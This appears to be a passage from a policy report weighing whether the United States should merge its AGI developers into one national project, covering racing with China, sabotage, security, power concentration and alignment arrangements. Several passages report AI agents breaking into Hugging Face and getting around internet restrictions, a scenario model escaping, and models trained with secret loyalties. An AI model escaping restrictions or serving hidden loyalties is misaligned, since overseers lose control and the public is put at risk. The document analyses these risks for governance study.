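| Genesis Mission | Running | American companies, with the government as a customer | Shared resources for science |
| International body on containment | Requested by scientists | Companies, under common standards | Regulation |
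| Bills to ban superintelligence | Before legislators | Companies, up to a legal limit | Prohibition without a central project |
| European public laboratory | Proposed | A public developer alongside the companies | One more developer |
| The Commission's AGI programme | Recommended in 2024, not adopted | Companies under federal contract | Possibly a step towards centralisation |

### What would have to change

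A national AGI project in the United States would need a different purpose from Genesis, and it would also need control over the AI companies. Trump could change Genesis's purpose with another order. Its platform already has supercomputers, staff used to handling secrets, and partnerships with AI developers. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists xAI as one of the partners. A government that wanted to start quickly would probably use this platform.

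Getting control of the companies is much harder. The President could try to use the Defense Production Act, though the companies might sue, or he could persuade them to merge, as OpenBrain's rivals do in *AI 2027*. He would also need to pay for training runs that private investors now fund, and Congress has just refused him $1.2 billion for a much less controversial purpose. Engadget reports that Democrats won majorities in the November elections. They may be even less willing to give Trump control of the country's most powerful AI, unless another incident worries them more than giving him that control does.

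The next obvious occasion to change policy is the Force's report in February. If Clayton recommended a national project, his comments about being first suggest that it would look more like the Commission's than the one Hastings-Woodhouse designed. The safeguards would have to be won separately, since her board needs an act of Congress.

A joint project with allies would need at least one large government to propose it, and none of the measures above proposes one. On international cooperation, Trump's Genesis order only asks his science adviser to identify opportunities for "international scientific collaboration". The other democracies don't need American permission to form the coalition that MacAskill hopes for, and they could do so while their control of chipmaking equipment still gives them leverage.

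The incident channel with China would have to expand to include exchanges of information that each side could verify, starting with the locations of chips. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States limit its own companies and invite China to do the same. This would not require a treaty first, but the American government would have to be willing to go without an agreement for a while. Clayton's first public argument, however, was that the danger lies in coming second.

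## One project or several: testing the claimed safety gains

No government had merged its AI companies by the end of 2026, so the case for or against a merger rests mostly on argument. The fullest analysis is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a research note that Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote for Forethought in 2024 and revised in March 2025. Hadshar and Davidson define centralising as merging all the existing AGI projects or closing all but the leading one, and they mostly treat "Western" as American. They compare this with regulating several companies, which could also reduce some of the dangers, so they ask how much centralising would add.

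### Racing between American companies

A single project would have no domestic rivals, but Hadshar and Davidson think this might help less than it seems. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and a government could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to seem responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

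Customer pressure may not stop companies from releasing misaligned AI. One commenter on Forethought's note said that OpenAI's o3 and later models had made it seem somewhat more likely that companies would release misaligned AI and people would complain but keep using it.

Another reader offered an argument for a merger that Hadshar and Davidson had left out. Building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are aligned and others misaligned. One misaligned ball might cause a catastrophe, so the world should draw as few balls as it can. Even if nobody hurried, five careful projects would still take the risk five times.

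Suppose each project has a 10% chance of building a catastrophically misaligned system. If five projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five avoid disaster is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one fails is 41%. If they all use the same methods and would all fail together, the risk is still 10%, and merging them would not reduce it. Real projects would probably fall between these two cases. If there is a 7% chance that a shared method fails in every project, and separate risks bring each project's total to 10%, the combined risk from five projects is about 21%.

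The leading American companies train their models in similar ways, which suggests that their risks are strongly correlated, but they differ in how careful they are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of the 72 could afford to train a frontier model. Among those that can, the most optimistic developer may decide for everyone when a system is safe enough to build. A merger would replace several judgements with one, which might also be too optimistic.

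Davidson replied that one good project could also save the others. A company that solved alignment might share the solution. If one project found strong evidence that ordinary training produces models that secretly plot against their developers, he expected every project to work much harder on detecting and preventing such plotting. Suppose each of five independent projects has a 40% chance of solving alignment. There is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, but only a 1% chance that all five do. Five projects are therefore much better than one if the world needs only one success, but much worse if it needs all five to succeed.

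One reader thought the world couldn't survive even one misaligned system, because attacking people is easier than defending them. An aligned system built three months before a misaligned one might not help much. Companies might also refuse to share a valuable discovery with their competitors. Davidson suggested that, at current levels of capability, an aligned system does more good than a misaligned one does harm, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that might end the world. That would favour merging projects late, but in AI Futures' later scenario the merger comes so late that the AI system Agent-4 has time to escape.

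In 2026, companies sometimes slowed down voluntarily. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and stopped more work in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

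But in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and had made pausing depend partly on its position in the race with competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They didn't ask any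 company to slow down yet. Experts told Nolan that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want an outside body to check that everyone has slowed down at the same time.

These events are fairly consistent with each other. The companies were able to pause parts of their work for weeks after a widely known accident. Stopping for six months because of an ambiguous test result would be much harder, and no company has done it. A merger would remove the domestic part of that difficulty, but so would an enforceable rule covering every company, which is closer to what the signatories wanted.

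### Racing with China

A merger is supposed to lengthen America's lead by pooling its chips. But Hadshar and Davidson expect that China might respond by merging its own companies, and it might do this faster. Suppose the United States is 12 months from AGI and China is 18 months away:

| | United States reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
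| Only the United States works 50% faster | 8 months | 18 months | 10 months |
| Both work 50% faster | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |

If American work speeds up by 50%, the merger still shortens the American lead when China speeds up by more than about 29%. A four-month lead could allow as much safety research as six months did before, if safety work also sped up by 50%. But extra chips speed up experiments much more than they speed up human review of the results.

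The merger might not speed up American work at all. Hadshar and Davidson mention bureaucracy, less innovation, and Chinese attempts to interfere, such as a blockade of Taiwan. Some readers thought a slowdown was more likely, since progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and experiments, and the best of several competing companies would probably make them better than a single project. One blamed the slow progress of nuclear fusion on central funding, most of which went to supporters of one reactor design for about half a century. Another replied that fusion was slow because the necessary materials hadn't existed. A slowdown would give alignment researchers more time, but only until China caught up.

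China may not be racing to build AGI yet. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of it in the Chinese government's public statements and actions, and they cite research that traces most talk of a race to people and companies in the United States. The American government hasn't always acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Chinese officials would find it hard to ignore a project named after the Manhattan Project, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

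Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They start from two beliefs that its advocates hold, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. A government that expected its nuclear weapons to become useless would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid that danger:

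- China doesn't understand what is at stake, in which case the United States has no need to race.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous datacentres.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, in which case the American lead is too short to spend on safety.

They say a decisive advantage also makes it harder to keep control of the AI. Gradual progress would let other countries keep up or step in, so the advantage would probably come from very rapid improvement, which would leave little time to develop new safety methods.

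Katzke and Futerman therefore expect each government to prefer mutual restraint and to race only if it thinks the other will. In their example, each gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0, but their table mistakenly swaps these two figures, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing. A government should therefore hold back if *p* is more than one ninth, or about 11%. Inspections wouldn't have to be perfect to give it that much confidence.

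The threshold is low because the example makes falling behind only slightly worse than a race between two equals. Aschenbrenner thinks falling behind could mean permanent domination. If the payoff for falling behind were −50 instead of 0, a government would need to be about 86% sure that its rival would also hold back. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision.

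This is an argument against racing, and several companies can race just as one project can. A government might also merge its companies to slow them down. But China would have trouble telling such a merger from one meant to speed them up, so the government would need to provide inspectable proof of restraint from the start.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would go to war over a datacentre. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine attacking a nuclear-armed country over apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly in an intelligence explosion. A Manhattan Project for AI would be designed to cause such an explosion.

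### Sabotage

A rival has less drastic options than war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine an American project in a desert compound, which China could watch by satellite. They expect that China would spy on it, then bribe or blackmail insiders, or have hackers corrupt its training so that the model performed worse than expected. The developers might not notice the sabotage, because training runs often have disappointing results anyway. If that failed, China could attack the site's cooling systems or a nearby power station, and finally fire missiles at the datacentres. Building the datacentres underground would take three to five times as long and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

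Hendrycks and his colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. No country can expect to finish a bid for domination, so the threat might postpone superintelligence without a treaty. *AI 2040* would deliberately create a similar threat by putting each country's datacentres within the other's reach.

The threat of sabotage works only if each government can see and damage the other's project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that security would have to keep models from terrorists but still let rival countries in. Advocates of a national project want it to keep everyone out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if AI made projects resistant to hacking and secret sabotage, the only threat left would be missiles. A very secure project might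 therefore be more dangerous to build than a less secure one, because rivals could not copy it or secretly slow it down.

### Keeping the weights secret

If a thief has a 50% chance of stealing a model from any one project, three equally protected companies give the thief an 87.5% chance of getting at least one. One of the note's readers assumed that a thief who had to divide resources might have only a 33% chance against each company, which still gives a 70% chance overall. But a national project would be a more valuable target. If that attracted enough extra effort to raise the thief's chance against it from 50% to 70%, it would be no more secure than the three companies in the reader's example. All these numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates.

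A larger project also has more people to bribe and more buildings to guard. If the government replaces three companies of 100 people each with a project of 1,000, it more than triples the number of possible spies. A single project might also provoke attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. If the companies stayed separate, the government could still provide or require strong security at their sites. But the reader who supplied the theft figures expected security to vary between companies, so the worst-protected one would still be the easiest to steal from.

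Hadshar and Davidson guess that a merger would do more to keep model weights from terrorists and small countries than from China. Better security might deter weaker thieves altogether, whereas China has the skill to keep trying and would have more reason to after an American merger. A merger would therefore help prevent misuse but do little to secure a lead over China, which is Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting security.

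### Pooled chips, money and people

The need for funding is no longer a good reason for a national project. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of America's GDP, which would be roughly $125 billion a year today. Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon plan $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, nearly six times as much, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of that will go on things other than AI, and most of the AI chips will serve customers rather than train new models. Even so, a government would struggle to match the sum, and Congress has already refused a far smaller request linked to the Genesis Mission.

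If five equal developers merged and pooled their existing chips, they could train a model with five times the computing power each has alone. With algorithms improving threefold a year, that would equal about a year and a half of algorithmic progress. This jump would happen only once, and it would also bring dangerous systems closer. The gain for safety would depend on how much of the computing power went to alignment, and a law could set that share for separate companies too.

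The case for pooling researchers is stronger, because alignment experts are few and could all work on the most capable model. But if the managers of a single project backed the wrong approach, nobody elsewhere would be trying another. The managers could avoid this by funding competing teams, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, but that would keep some of the duplication a merger is supposed to remove.

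### Authority to stop, and the will to use it

In 2026 the American government showed that it could hold back a model without owning its developer. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. The government acted "with few rules or transparency", in Nolan's words, and restricted only the use of finished models. A model that is dangerous during training or internal company use would need a different kind of control.

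Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring companies to get a central body's approval before they train a significantly more capable model. The reader who proposed the urn replied that this would be centralisation, because one authority would decide who could train what. Davidson prefers to use the word only for a single project that does all the pre-training, the first stage in which a general model learns from huge amounts of data. If the companies stayed separate under one regulator, the government could halt all of them without giving any of them a monopoly. This arrangement might therefore provide much of what a merger offers here.

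That depends on a competent regulator, and Hadshar and Davidson list regulation failing among the main ways they could be wrong. A government that already ran the only project would know more about the work and have fewer datacentres to shut down. A single project would also be easier to stop under a treaty, since inspectors would only have to watch one organisation.

A government with the authority to pause AI development might not use it. If it merged its companies to beat China, its officials would find it politically harder to pause, even if the merger gave them a longer lead. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials in a race might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, who, they say, set a limit of three in a million, more than 30,000 times lower, for the chance that the first atomic bomb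 would ignite the atmosphere.

Rendall and colleagues make a similar objection to Aschenbrenner's assumption that an American government with a lead would want to spend it on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. Clayton's remark about the risk of not being first doesn't suggest otherwise. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence for Aschenbrenner's assumption, because they show that an organisation in a race will stop after an accident it can't ignore. But a national project would do much of its work in secret, so it might be able to ignore more accidents. Outsiders learned of the July break-in partly because the victim was another company, which detected the attack and reported it.

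### What a merger would do to power

A merged project would have more chips and staff than any company has now, and no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, because competition is what makes companies sell good products quickly and cheaply. A monopoly could sell weaker models and keep the strongest for itself, leaving the rest of the world with less capable AI to protect its interests. Hadshar and Davidson add that the government would become more closely involved with one project than with each of several, because the President and senior officials have limited time. The project and the government would each become less able to check the other.

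A small group inside a single project might use its AI to seize power. It could train the models to have what Davidson and Hadshar call secret loyalties, which are hidden biases towards the interests of the developers or a few other people. The models might then give advice that subtly favoured the group, or obey a secret command. Several projects would mean more outside experts who could detect this. But Hadshar and Davidson concede that competition also makes such a plot harder to catch, because a chief executive in a fierce race can more easily justify skipping the checks that would expose it.

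Advocates of racing have particular difficulty dismissing this danger because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, whoever controls a superintelligence that could overpower China's army could probably use it to overpower America's too. Aschenbrenner relies on courts and on officers who refuse illegal orders, but a government with superintelligent weapons might need far fewer officers. Katzke and Futerman think the system itself would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Working out how to do that takes public debate as well as engineering, and a secret race leaves little time for either.

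Hadshar and Davidson consider several checks on a single project:

- It could do only pre-training and safety testing, and have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them.
- The law could restrict its right to make money, advertise, lobby politicians or invest in media companies.
- It could have to publish information about its models' capabilities and its analysis of the risks.

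Hadshar and Davidson don't think any plan they have seen for checks on a single project is strong enough. A company in a competitive market has to serve its customers to survive, but a monopoly serves them because a rule requires it, and the government can change the rule. They ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become enormously powerful.

Keeping several companies wouldn't guarantee a balance of power either. The first to automate AI research might gain such a lead that it controlled almost the whole economy. To prevent that, Hadshar and Davidson propose requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). If effective computing power grew tenfold each year, rivals would never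 be more than about a year behind, but each sale of weights would create another copy to guard.

Their very tentative view that concentrated power makes a merger harmful overall depends heavily on their estimate that the risk of an AI takeover is below 10%. Suppose the risk is 8% and a merger would halve it. The merger lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, so it does more harm than good if it raises the risk of dictatorship by 5 points, assuming both outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 50%, the same merger lowers it by 25 points, which far outweighs the 5 points added. Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040* put the risk at 55% even with American regulation, which gives him more reason to accept a merger, though Plan B, which includes one, does only slightly better.

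Hadshar and Davidson could also be wrong if China couldn't respond to a merger, perhaps for lack of chips, if only one project could get good enough security, or if the government designed a single project better than they expect. They don't think a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second developer could still make a profit. The government could get closely involved through defence contracts without merging the developers.

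They think the difference between good and bad versions matters more than the number of projects. An accountable project with real limits on its power might be better than several companies under rules that waste their time and miss the dangers. Well-regulated companies would be better than a monopoly run by a few people close to the President. The cases differ as much in who could stop the work, and in what researchers would do about alignment, as in whether anyone holds a monopoly:

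| Case | Who controls the work | Monopoly? | Who could stop it | How it would achieve alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US government, through the Army | Within the United States | The President, but nobody set a point for reconsidering | Doesn't apply; physicists and engineers checked for particular dangers |
| CERN | Member states | No | The Council | Doesn't apply; physicists published their safety arguments |
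| Aschenbrenner's Project | US government, through merged companies | Among Western developers | The government, by rules he leaves open | People align the first somewhat superhuman systems, which align their successors |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's version | US government | Within the United States | Any technical employee, the President or an independent board | No method of her own; work stops without a convincing safety case |
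| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | One company, with government oversight | Mostly, within the United States | A committee of officials and executives | Researchers read a model's reasoning as they train it, then each model checks the next |
| MAGIC | Member states | Worldwide, above a training limit | The consortium, by voting rules still to be written | Researchers study more predictable designs and scale up only with proof of safety |
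| Intelsat for AGI | US-led consortium | Among members | The United States alone, in most circumstances; perhaps other founders with kill switches | Left to the companies it hires |
| *AI 2040* | Companies in many countries | No | The American and Chinese governments, together or by disabling each other's datacentres | Researchers contain untrusted models, then use honest ones for years of research |
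| American companies in late 2026 | Each company | No | Each company for itself; the government has restricted some releases | Each company's own training, testing and monitoring, with no proven method for superintelligence |
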